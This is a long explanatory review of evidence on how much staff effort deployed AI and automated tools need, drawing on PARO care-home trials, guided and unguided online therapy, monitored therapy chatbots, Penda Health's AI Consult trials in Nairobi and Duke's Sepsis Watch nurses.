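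This is a sensible account of good practice, and the goodbye might well have spared some residents in Queensland their annoyance when the seal was taken away. But the ward had only just begun to use PARO, and its psychology staff led all the sessions. The study had nothing to compare the sessions with, and some of the health workers interviewed had delivered them and may have been inclined to think their own part important. The importance of a skilled facilitator is best treated as a hypothesis to test in a trial, which is roughly how Shoesmith and colleagues present their findings.

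The newest trial reduced the staff's role equally in every home, so it did not compare different levels of staff involvement. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) covered six homes in Japan. Staff put PARO on a table in the common room for an hour, told residents it was there and invited them to play with it. The researchers told staff to help residents reach the robot and to step in if someone monopolised it, but otherwise not to get involved. A lottery decided whether each home did this once or three times a week for a month.

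Care workers' reported burden fell by 3.3 points more in the homes with three sessions (95 percent interval 0.3 to 6.3). Residents' symptoms improved by 2.0 points more, which could be due to chance (−0.2 to 4.1). The result suggests that a robot may give staff some relief even when nobody leads the session. It is still quite fragile, because the pandemic cut the trial short at 85 residents, the homes with more sessions started with much milder symptoms, and the care workers who rated their own burden knew how often PARO was used. PARO's developer is a co-author of the paper, though he took no part in choosing the homes or in collecting and analysing the data.

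Inoue and colleagues aimed to minimise human influence but recommend thorough training for carers, because earlier research suggests that robots work better when carers are involved. Their trial can't test this, since staff did much the same thing in both groups.

No PARO trial yet seems to have randomly assigned people to sessions with or without a facilitator. The design would be simple, with an assistant bringing the robot to every resident, then staying to encourage half of them and leaving the other half alone with it. But if a facilitator added 0.2 SD, about the size of PARO's effect on pleasure in Queensland, the trial would need roughly 780 residents for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, nearly twice as many as Moyle and colleagues enrolled. Clustering would probably add little to that number, because on most of the video measures residents of the same home were hardly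 more alike than residents of different homes.

### Online therapy with and without a guide

Researchers have compared guided and unguided online therapy far more often. These programmes teach cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Most are not AI in the sense that a language model is. In the guided version, a person also helps the patient with the content of the therapy, often through written messages.

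Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021), in *Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, obtained the original patient records from 39 trials and analysed 8,107 people in 36 of them. They measured depression on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. At the end of treatment, people with a guide scored 0.8 points lower than people without one (95 percent interval 0.2 to 1.4), or about 0.15 SD.

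Only five of the trials compared guided with unguided therapy. The others compared one version with usual care or a waiting list, and a network meta-analysis combines all these comparisons. For example, guided therapy beat usual care by 1.7 points and unguided therapy beat it by 0.9, which implies a difference of 0.8 points. This method is better than comparing one PARO trial with another, because each therapy is compared with a control group from its own trial. But it assumes that the guided and unguided trials were alike in other ways that affect the benefit.

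The share of the benefit that remains without a guide depends on what patients would otherwise get. Unguided therapy had about half the benefit of guided therapy when both were compared with usual care (0.9 points versus 1.7), and about three-quarters when both were compared with a waiting list (2.5 points versus 3.3). The first figure applies to a health service that can offer usual care, and the second to one whose patients would otherwise wait.

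Having a guide made more difference to whether people finished. Patients completed an average of 76 percent of the sessions with a guide and 54 percent without one. Study dropout was 25 percent with a guide and 29 percent without. If the benefit were proportional to the sessions completed, unguided therapy would keep 71 percent of it, which is within the range above. Much of a guide's value could therefore come from getting people to continue, though these figures can't establish that.

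Karyotaki and colleagues found no evidence of a difference between guided and unguided online therapy six or twelve months after patients entered the trials. People without a guide may catch up, but the gap may also have closed partly because the benefit of online therapy in general faded. By twelve months, guided therapy was only 0.5 points better than usual care, with an interval that just included zero. Only eight trials followed people for that long.

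People with mild symptoms (5 to 9 points on the PHQ-9 at the start) seem to do about as well without a guide, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit. The benefit of having a guide grew with the severity of the depression. Among people with moderate symptoms, scores at least halved for 46 percent of those with a guide and 39 percent of those without. Among people with moderately severe symptoms, the figures were 55 and 40 percent. A service that has to cut its guides would therefore lose the least benefit by cutting them for patients with mild symptoms.

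The guides in these trials ranged from trained lay people to licensed psychologists, and Karyotaki and colleagues found no strong evidence that the guides' qualifications affected results. Only five or six trials were at either end of this range, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, a service under pressure to save money could reasonably try cheaper guides before it tried having none.

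Later studies mostly agree that unguided programmes do some good. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders*, a meta-analysis of 168 trials with 22,144 patients, found that guided and unguided programmes both worked for most of the disorders, though the certainty of the evidence was low or very low for six of the eight. For depression, *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression and Anxiety Among Adults* pooled 34 trials and put the effect of unguided programmes at 0.31 SD, or 0.22 SD after excluding the weakest trials and allowing for unpublished ones.

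The effect on dropout is less consistent. In the depression trial reported in *Working alliance and its link to guidance in an internet-based intervention for depressive disorders*, 12.6 percent of people with a guide dropped out by the end of treatment, compared with 22.7 percent of those without one. The two groups' symptoms differed by 0.20 SD, which was not statistically significant but is close to Karyotaki and colleagues' estimate. But for eating disorders, *Self-Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* pooled 11 comparisons and found almost identical dropout with and without a guide. A service that treats several conditions can't assume that cutting its guides would have the same effect on all of them.

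Karyotaki and colleagues counted a programme as "unguided" if it offered technical help and automated messages but no support with the therapy itself. People in a trial have usually also had contact with researchers, who enrol them and ask them to fill in questionnaires. Somebody who downloads a programme on their own has none of this, and may well give up sooner than the unguided patients in these trials did.

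### Can software do the encouraging?

If a guide mainly encourages people to continue, a program might be able to do the same with reminders. Part of this argument is well supported, because what helps in guidance may not require much expertise. *Adherence to Internet-Based Mobile-Supported Stress Management* pooled three trials of an online stress course. Participants completed 71 percent of the course when coaches gave feedback on the content, 69 percent when coaches concentrated on encouraging them to continue, and 42 percent with only administrative contact. The types of support came from separate trials, so the participants may also have differed, but the results give little sign that expert feedback kept people on the course better than encouragement did.

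It is much less clear that a machine can provide the encouragement. *Dismantling, optimising, and personalising internet cognitive behavioural therapy for depression* (2021) used 76 trials to estimate what each part of an online programme contributes. Adding human and automated encouragement together cut the odds of dropping out of treatment by about two-thirds (odds ratio 0.32, 95 percent credible interval 0.13 to 0.93). In a programme that 40 percent of patients would otherwise abandon, that would lower dropout to about 18 percent, though the true figure could be anywhere from 8 to 38 percent. This result supports using both kinds of encouragement, but it doesn't show what would happen if a service kept the automated emails and removed the staff.

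The unguided programmes in Karyotaki and colleagues' analysis are better evidence on that. They were allowed to send automated messages, and patients still completed 22 percentage points less of the treatment than patients with a human guide. But not all of these programmes used reminders, and some reminders were probably poor. In another study, cited in the stress-course paper, people who got reminders completed 35 percent of the modules, about half the rate with human encouragement in that paper's own trials.

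Human support doesn't always improve adherence. *The Influence of Three Modes of Human Support on Attrition and Adherence to a Web- and Mobile App–Based Mental Health Promotion Intervention* cites a review in which it did so in only four of nine studies. The fair comparison is therefore between good reminders and the human support a service can actually provide, which may be a hurried message once a week.

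A physical robot might be harder to ignore than an email. Konijn, Peeper and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT*, tested this in two small studies of students. In the first, 39 students took three short sessions from a text website, an on-screen avatar or a small humanoid robot called NAO. The robot group reported doing far more of the exercises between sessions. But they had to travel to meet the robot, while the others took part online, and keeping an appointment may have made them take the course more seriously.

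In the second study, all 22 students came to a laboratory, where they used either the robot or a picture of it on a laptop. This time the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they thought about or acted on the advice. The robot group attended every session and the laptop group attended 87 percent, but that difference came from two students who dropped out. The robot's large advantage in the first study may therefore have come mostly from the appointment. A clinic could offer appointments without buying a robot, although somebody would have to arrange them.

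### Chatbots that staff monitor

Besides sending reminders, language-model chatbots can answer a patient's questions and suggest a smaller step when the patient sounds discouraged, which is much of what a human guide does in writing. But staff may be watching in the background during trials of these chatbots, so the results may not show how well the chatbots work alone.

In a 2025 trial, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, or to join a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in if a user seemed to be at risk or the chatbot gave a bad answer. Because the trial compared monitored use of Therabot with no use at all, it tested the chatbot and its monitors together.

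The monitors checked Therabot's replies only after users had received them, whereas the LearnLM tutors reviewed every message before it was sent. The monitors therefore probably contributed little to most users' improvement. They mainly supervised safety, and they were valuable in a small number of dangerous conversations.

A trial that measures average symptoms would barely show the effect of removing such monitors. Suppose 100 people used a chatbot unmonitored in a study and none came to serious harm. The true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 percent, or 300 people in a service with 10,000 users. To justify removing the monitors, a provider would need evidence from thousands of conversations showing how often staff had to intervene and whether an automatic alarm would have caught the same cases. It could collect this evidence before removing the monitors by running the alarm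 alongside them and counting the cases it missed.

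## Clinical decision support: studies of the tool and of the effort to get it used

Patients usually choose to use a therapy programme, but clinicians often get an AI tool because their employer installed it. Clinicians can ignore the tool and still treat their patients, so the employer may need staff to promote it. Staff at Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, did a lot to promote AI Consult, a language-model tool that checks clinicians' work for mistakes. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who aren't doctors but can diagnose and prescribe after about three years of study and a supervised internship.

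### From a button to automatic alerts

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, was a button in the electronic medical record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in about 60 percent of visits. Other counts are lower, partly because they cover earlier months. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4 to 47 percent of visits over eight months of 2024.

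Obong'o and colleagues credit structured support for this rise, including "clinical champions" who promoted the tool among their peers. The software hardly changed in those months, so improvements to it are unlikely to explain the rise. But clinicians also came to trust the tool as they used it more, and the study had no comparison group without champions.

Even with champions, clinicians didn't use the button in many visits. Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, said this was because they didn't always have time to read the answer and often felt they didn't need it (Park, 2025, *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*). In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians did use the button, and in 62 percent the clinician made no changes in response.

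The second version, from January 2025, doesn't wait for a click. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important part of the record and moves on, the program sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and displays one of three signals:

- Green is a tick, which means the model found no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell for moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up for serious safety concerns, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

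The clinician makes the final decision, even after a red alert. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit by a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The clinical officer got a yellow alert to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard signs of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

Before this redesign, champions had to get clinicians to open the tool. Afterward it opened automatically, but clinicians could still dismiss the alerts, so Penda's staff turned to persuading them to act on what they read.

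### The 2025 study and Penda's active deployment

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the counts for their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The physicians found diagnostic errors in about 29 percent of visits with the tool and 35 percent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 percent of visits with it and 57 percent without it.

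Almost all of the study's authors work for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians, took part in the analysis and advised on the tool's development. Both organisations have an interest in AI Consult's success. OpenAI also has an interest in the view that clinics now need better deployment more than better models. Its *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) puts this view strongly: "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor."

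The main results come only from the period after 1 March. In the month-long induction period before that, clinicians got some training at the start but no continuing push to use the tool. Penda's managers noticed that clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved, even though most of the alerts seemed sound. They responded with what Korom and colleagues call active deployment, an organisation's deliberate work to get its staff to use a tool, beyond making it available.

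| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| Peer champions at each clinic | Showed colleagues how they used the tool and gave weekly coaching |
| Branch managers | Explained why the tool mattered and what its limits were, and helped with one-to-one coaching |
| Clinical leaders | Used training sessions to discuss real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert |
| Quality managers | Tracked unresolved red alerts, told each clinician how they ranked among their peers, and praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well |

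Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. Penda also coached them to write their notes during the visit, so that an alert would arrive while they could still change the treatment.

The tool's measured benefit was mostly larger after this work began. The table shows how many fewer errors clinicians with AI Consult made than those without it, with 95 percent intervals.

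| Type of error | Induction period | Active deployment |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Clinicians with the tool also came to leave fewer red alerts unresolved. At the start of induction, 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda could count these in the group without the tool because the program ran there without showing clinicians its alerts. During active deployment, the figure fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others.

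### Reasons other than coaching for the improvement

Korom and colleagues conclude that active deployment was a key factor in the tool's success. It probably helped, but the study doesn't isolate its effect, because Penda randomly assigned the tool but began active deployment on the same date for everyone who had it.

The improvement in error rates is also uncertain. If we treat the two periods as independent, the reduction in treatment errors was about 8 percentage points larger during active deployment (rough 95 percent interval −1 to 18), and the reduction in diagnostic errors was about 10 points larger (−5 to 24). Only the interval for history-taking excludes zero, and only narrowly. The tool's benefit for the choice of tests was slightly smaller after coaching began.

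The fall in unresolved red alerts is much clearer, but Penda also revised the model's instructions and the alert thresholds during induction. One aim was to stop the program from requiring blood pressure readings that Penda doesn't routinely take from children. These revisions alone can't easily explain the fall. If they had simply made red alerts rarer, the rate should also have fallen in the group where the program ran invisibly.

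Speed and reliability are more serious rival explanations, because they affect only clinicians who can see the alerts. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the system had become too slow to give advice in time. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Early in the induction period, red alerts also didn't appear reliably, a problem that coaching clinicians couldn't fix. An infant with low oxygen levels died after a visit in which AI Consult generated several red alerts, and Penda's reviewers couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen them.

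Clinicians with the tool also seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before it could flag them. The share of their visits in which the first check of any part of the record came back red fell from 45 to 35 percent over the study, while it stayed at 45 to 50 percent among clinicians without the tool. They may have learned much of this through practice, without a coach.

The physicians rated only the records, so fuller notes could also have made similar care look better. Penda ranked clinicians on their unresolved alerts, and one way to clear an alert was to write more in the record. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Care can also be judged by other means, as in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), which used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate language-model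 advice at two Nigerian clinics.

Still, an unresolved alert was a fairly good sign of a real problem. The physicians found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits that ended with a red treatment alert and 34 percent of those that ended with a green one. So the fall in unresolved alerts probably reflects some improvement in care as well as fuller notes.

The coaching may even have reduced errors on its own. Discussing difficult cases and writing notes while the patient is still there are good practice in any clinic. The study can't rule this out because it tested the tool and the coaching together.

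Penda could have learned more by finishing its repairs first, giving everyone the tool, and then starting the coaching at a random half of the clinics. This would have compared coached and uncoached clinicians using the same software in the same weeks, although with only 15 clinics the result would have been imprecise. A factorial design could also have included clinics with coaching but no tool.

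### The 2026 randomised trial

Four days after the first study ended, Penda's clinics began enrolling patients in a larger test of whether AI Consult improves their health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Some of the paper's authors work for Penda, but OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis.

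The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning to a clinic with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians judged the reported events.

Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients with AI Consult and 2.0 percent without it. But after adjustment, the estimated odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent interval 0.55 to 1.08).

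This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. The lottery assigned clinical officers, and the share of patients who saw an officer with the tool differed widely between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, 90 patients saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the tool reduces the share of patients whose treatment fails from 4 percent to 3 percent at one clinic and from 1 percent to 0.5 percent at another.

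| | Patients with the tool | Failures | Patients without it | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic | 800 | 24 | 200 | 8 |
| Second clinic | 200 | 1 | 800 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 25 (2.5%) | 1,000 | 16 (1.6%) |

The tool appears harmful in the totals because most of its patients went to the clinic where treatment fails more often. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion. The trial's adjusted analysis does roughly that and also accounts for differences between individual officers. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics.

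The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it's still uncertain. There were only 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic, and the interval includes no effect. The researchers estimate that the tool led to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

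A panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged that officers had fully followed the advice in 19.5 percent of cases, partly followed it in 57.3 percent and not followed it in 23.2 percent. The panel rated about 92 percent of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. It considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72 percent of cases.

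This suggests that there was plenty left for a coach to do. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might give better advice, but officers often disregarded at least part of the good advice they already had. A coach would also have to teach officers when to reject the tool's advice. In the safety review of the earlier version, 115 of the 1,469 answers contained potentially harmful recommendations, and clinicians adopted 67 of them at least in part. Pushing clinicians to clear every alert could lead them to adopt more harmful recommendations.

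Running the model cost an average of $0.04 per patient, less than the roughly $0.15 per patient saved on antibiotics with the tool. Neither figure includes the cost of the people who promote and maintain AI Consult. The model would cost around $16,000 a year at Penda's 400,000 annual visits, so even a small team of coaches could cost more.

### Did the support continue during the trial?

It is unclear from the trial's report whether active deployment continued. Agweyu and colleagues write that "no additional incentives or enforcement mechanisms were introduced to promote uptake", and describe the trial as a test of the tool in routine care. That rules out a new campaign for the trial, but the champions may still have been coaching and clinicians may still have been getting their personal rankings, since both might have counted as routine by April.

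Some support remained. Penda had regular audits, peer review and performance feedback through its medical record system. Clinic staff had also just been through seven weeks of active deployment, and habits from that period may have lasted into the trial.

The earlier study could also have made the tool look less useful in the trial. The trial assigned officers to groups in a new random draw, so some officers in its control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. If they had learned to avoid common mistakes, as the fall in first-check red alerts suggests, they would have kept some of the tool's benefit after losing access to it.

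The two studies used different main outcomes, so together they don't show that AI Consult worked with active deployment and stopped working without it. The 2025 study measured errors that physicians found in records, while the 2026 study measured whether patients got better. Many people who visit a primary care clinic have an illness that will pass anyway, so even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may make only a small difference to patients, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

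The two studies had much the same results where they measured similar things. The trial's physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for both diagnoses and treatment plans when officers had the tool. In the 2025 study, active deployment didn't produce a clear benefit for patients either. About a week after their visit, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

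The ratings used different scales, so we can't tell whether the improvement in care was larger or smaller in the trial. We also can't compare alert handling directly, because the 20 percent figure from 2025 is a share of all visits, while the adherence figures from the trial are shares of red alerts. An officer who followed part of the advice might also still have left the alert red.

Visit times weakly suggest that clinicians engaged less with the alerts in the trial than in the 2025 study. In the 2025 study, the typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the extra time came mostly in visits where the program ran many checks. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. But control-group visits were also shorter in the trial, so the studies may have timed visits differently or included different patients.

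### Hospital alerts that a nurse checks first

AI Consult's alerts go straight to the person treating the patient. With other tools, some hospitals have a nurse or a central team check each alert first, as Duke does with Sepsis Watch. To save money, these hospitals could send the alerts directly to doctors instead.

The effect of having a nurse screen the alerts would depend on whether removing false alarms makes doctors more likely to act on the rest. Suppose a program issues 100 alerts and 20 of the patients really have sepsis. If doctors get every alert and act promptly on half of them, they treat 10 of the 20 in time. If a nurse instead passes on 18 of the real cases and 20 of the false alarms, and doctors trust her enough to act on 80 percent of her calls, they treat about 14 in time. But if they still act on only half, they treat 9, one fewer than without the nurse, even though the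 hospital is paying for her work. Checking also takes time, which matters with sepsis.

There is more research on whether alerts help at all than on whether a nurse should check them. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19 percent lower with an alert system (95 percent interval 9 to 29 percent). That figure is for having an alert system, so a hospital can't use it to decide whether a nurse should check the alerts.

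*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts had measured outcomes in real care. One of the three was a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68 percent of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour with the alerts, compared with about 60 percent under standard care. Like other package trials, it can't show how much of the 8-point gain would remain if the hospital changed who received the alert.

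A checking step can also create work. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* examined the children's intensive care unit at Mott Children's Hospital, where the bedside nurse fills in a second screening form after an automatic alert, to filter the alerts. The first alerts went off more than twice as often as the hospital wanted, and routine breathing treatments set off about 15 percent of them. Many came after staff had recognised severe sepsis. If a nurse didn't complete the form as the software required, the alert kept coming back.

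The study didn't compare this arrangement with alerts sent directly to doctors, so removing the nurse's check might have made results better or worse. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning wards either to have a nurse check the alerts or to send them straight to doctors, using the same program and thresholds in both groups. It would need to record missed cases and time to treatment as well as the number of alerts, because a nurse who passed on almost no alerts would reduce alarm fatigue but could miss patients who needed treatment.

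## Field studies of the unrecorded work behind deployed systems

Before a hospital tests whether it can do without the nurse who checks its AI system's alerts, it needs to know what that nurse does. Much of the work may not appear in any job description or software log, but researchers can learn about it by watching and interviewing staff.

These field studies usually cover one or two sites and have no comparison group, so they can't estimate the size of an effect. An observer can see a nurse read a patient's record before phoning a doctor, but not what the doctor would have done without the call. People who describe their own work may also overrate its importance.

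### Sepsis Watch, from risk score to phone call

Duke University's hospital began using Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had started fieldwork there before the launch, which Elish (2018), in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, describes, and later wrote about the nurses' role with Elizabeth Anne Watkins. In a separate study, Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight nurses and seven emergency doctors in the first months of use. Together with the project team's own papers, these studies show what happens between a risk score and a treatment:

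1. Every hour, the model estimates how likely each patient is to meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. It uses the patient's age, past illnesses, test results, vital signs and medicines. Separate software checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria.
2. A tablet displays each patient as a coloured card. Black means that the patient already meets the criteria, red means a risk score above 60 percent, and orange and yellow mean lower risks.
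3. A nurse from the rapid response team, which helps with urgent cases throughout the hospital, opens the records of the black and red patients. The nurse reads their symptoms, history, test results and the notes that emergency staff are writing.
4. The nurse phones the senior emergency doctor in charge of the patient and asks whether the doctor suspects sepsis.
5. If the doctor does, the nurse moves the patient to a treatment list and checks over the next six hours that staff complete each step, such as giving antibiotics and taking blood cultures. If a step is late, the nurse phones the bedside nurse.

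The nurse's follow-up on treatment may matter as much as the alert. According to Sendak and colleagues, Duke's clinicians thought most failures in treating sepsis came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses. In the months before the system launched, only 51 percent of emergency patients with sepsis got antibiotics and two standard blood tests within three hours. A manager who saw the nurse only as a filter for false alarms would overlook this follow-up.

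*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 14 patients a day met the criteria and another seven were at high risk. The original rules required a call about each patient, roughly ten in a 12-hour shift, from a nurse who also had other duties around the hospital.

### Managing rank and doubt

The calls were awkward at first. The nurses had rarely worked with the emergency doctors, who ranked above them, and some doctors asked whether the calls had something to do with lawsuits. One nurse told Sandhu that it would be hard to press for antibiotics when the doctors didn't know the nurses or what they did.

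The nurses developed their own ways of handling this. They grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call and avoided phoning just before a shift change. Some asked whether it was a good time to talk, or mentioned a detail from the record to show the doctor they had read it.

The nurses also had to handle doubts about the model, which doesn't give reasons for its scores. Dina Sarro, a nurse, said in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that when doctors asked why a patient was high-risk, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." At least one nurse made a point of not arguing when a doctor disagreed with an alert, since the doctor knew the patient and the nurse had only seen a screen.

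All this is part of what Elish and Watkins call repair work, meaning social repair rather than fixing the software. A new system can upset who tells whom what, and who may question whose judgement. People mend those relationships and expectations so that the system can be useful, as Data & Society explains in its introduction to a talk about the report.

Repair work isn't always helpful to patients. Some nurses didn't feel confident enough to call until more information appeared in the record, which used up some of the time an early warning is supposed to gain. Doctors complained that calls interrupted them, often without telling them anything new, but they also said they were more likely to ignore a pop-up than a person. The interviews can't show whether the calls did more good than harm, and four of Sandhu's 15 interviewees had helped design the programme.

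Duke's formal evaluation can't isolate the nurses' contribution either. BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 32,003 participants and defines the intervention as the model, the dashboard and the rapid response team together. Duke planned to compare patients before and after the launch rather than assign them at random.

Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals in June 2019. DIHI (2025), the Duke institute that developed the system, later listed an expansion of "Sepsis Watch 2.0" into one of them, Duke Regional Hospital. It is unclear whether rapid response nurses still check the alerts or how many hours this takes. Cheaper staffing may be possible, since one nurse Sandhu interviewed thought a nurse with a good general medical background could do the job.

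### Robots in care homes

Fieldwork in care homes has also found staff doing more than the technology's description suggests. For *Situated Analysis of Interactions between Cognitively Impaired Older Adults*, Chang, Šabanović and Huber watched ten people with dementia use PARO, a robotic seal, in weekly group sessions at a retirement community in Indiana in 2012. At first the therapist put PARO in the middle of a small table. Some residents looked at it without reaching out and others ignored it, although some of these residents had played with it in a pilot session.

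The therapist then began to carry PARO from resident to resident, stroke it in front of them and ask questions such as whether they remembered it. They became more willing to touch the robot and talk to each other. One woman said no when the therapist offered her PARO, but held and petted it once it was in her arms.

Some of this work may have arisen because six or seven people shared one robot, and some of them couldn't reach the table. In the Queensland trial, residents who had PARO to themselves paid attention to it with nobody leading the session. The Indiana therapists thought one-to-one use worked better. For example, caregivers gave PARO to a woman who usually screamed when the housekeeper changed her sheets, and it seemed to calm her. One-to-one use like this might save staff some effort.

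Other residents and the setting mattered too. People talked more when the group met outdoors or in the lobby, and they talked most on the one day that a lively, humorous resident joined in. A home that credited the benefit to its therapist alone, or to PARO alone, would overlook these influences. The study had ten residents, only three of whom came consistently, so it can't be used to measure how much each influence contributed.

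In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes a Japanese care home that tried out several robots, which mostly added to the staff's work. Staff gave up on Hug, a lifting machine, within days because it took too long to wheel from room to room. They had to watch residents who were using PARO, a robotic seal, and when Pepper, a humanoid robot, led exercises, a care worker stood next to it and copied its movements so that residents would follow. Some of the extra work may have been due to unfamiliarity, but even experienced staff would have to fetch, clean and supervise the machines.

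### A software robot that needed assistants

Automation can create similar work in an office. In *Frictions in Automating Routine Data Work*, Alastalo and Lehto (2025) followed a team of about ten data workers in a Finnish public health organisation for two and a half years. In 2023 the organisation bought a "robot", a program that emailed healthcare staff every Sunday if their patient records contained mistakes or gaps. It used fixed rules rather than AI, partly because the organisation was cautious about data protection. But like many AI tools, it was meant to take over a routine task and free people for other work.

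The program sometimes stopped sending emails, especially in its first months. The data workers called these periods its "vacations" and sent the emails themselves. One breakdown lasted for weeks before anyone noticed, because the team's supervisor, who normally checked on the program, was on holiday.

Even when the program worked, it depended on staff. Its emails gave the number of mistakes but, for data protection reasons, didn't link to them. Staff who couldn't find their mistakes contacted the data team or the colleagues who supported users of the record system. One of these colleagues described the job as being the "robot's robot". Many doctors ignored the emails. The supervisor eventually got approval from two top managers to write a stern letter on the program's behalf. The team saw no significant fall in the number of mistakes.

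Managers had a better opinion of the program than staff did. They thought it had drawn attention to record-keeping, which affects the organisation's state funding, and they overlooked some of the extra work. Both groups could be right about what they saw, since managers could see the attention but not the extra emails. Alastalo and Lehto may also have heard more about failures than successes, because much of their observation took place at weekly meetings, where people tend to bring up problems.

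### Nurses and AI alerts in 2026

Recent reporting suggests hospital staff still do a lot of this work. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), the Nevada nurse Adam Hart recalls a sepsis alert from a few years ago for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart refused because he had noticed a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys were weak and the fluid could end up in her lungs. A doctor intervened and ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

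In this case a nurse's judgement seems to have prevented harm, but this is Hart's own account, and the hospital wouldn't comment. Journalists are also less likely to hear from nurses who wrongly ignored an alert. Staff don't always improve on the system, as the reviews of red alerts at Penda's clinics showed.

False alarms create more routine work. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. That would be a lower rate than at Sepsis Watch, where about four in five high-risk flags were wrong. But Duke's nurses could dismiss a false alarm remotely, while Mitchell's hospital requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from other patients. An alert's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much work it creates.

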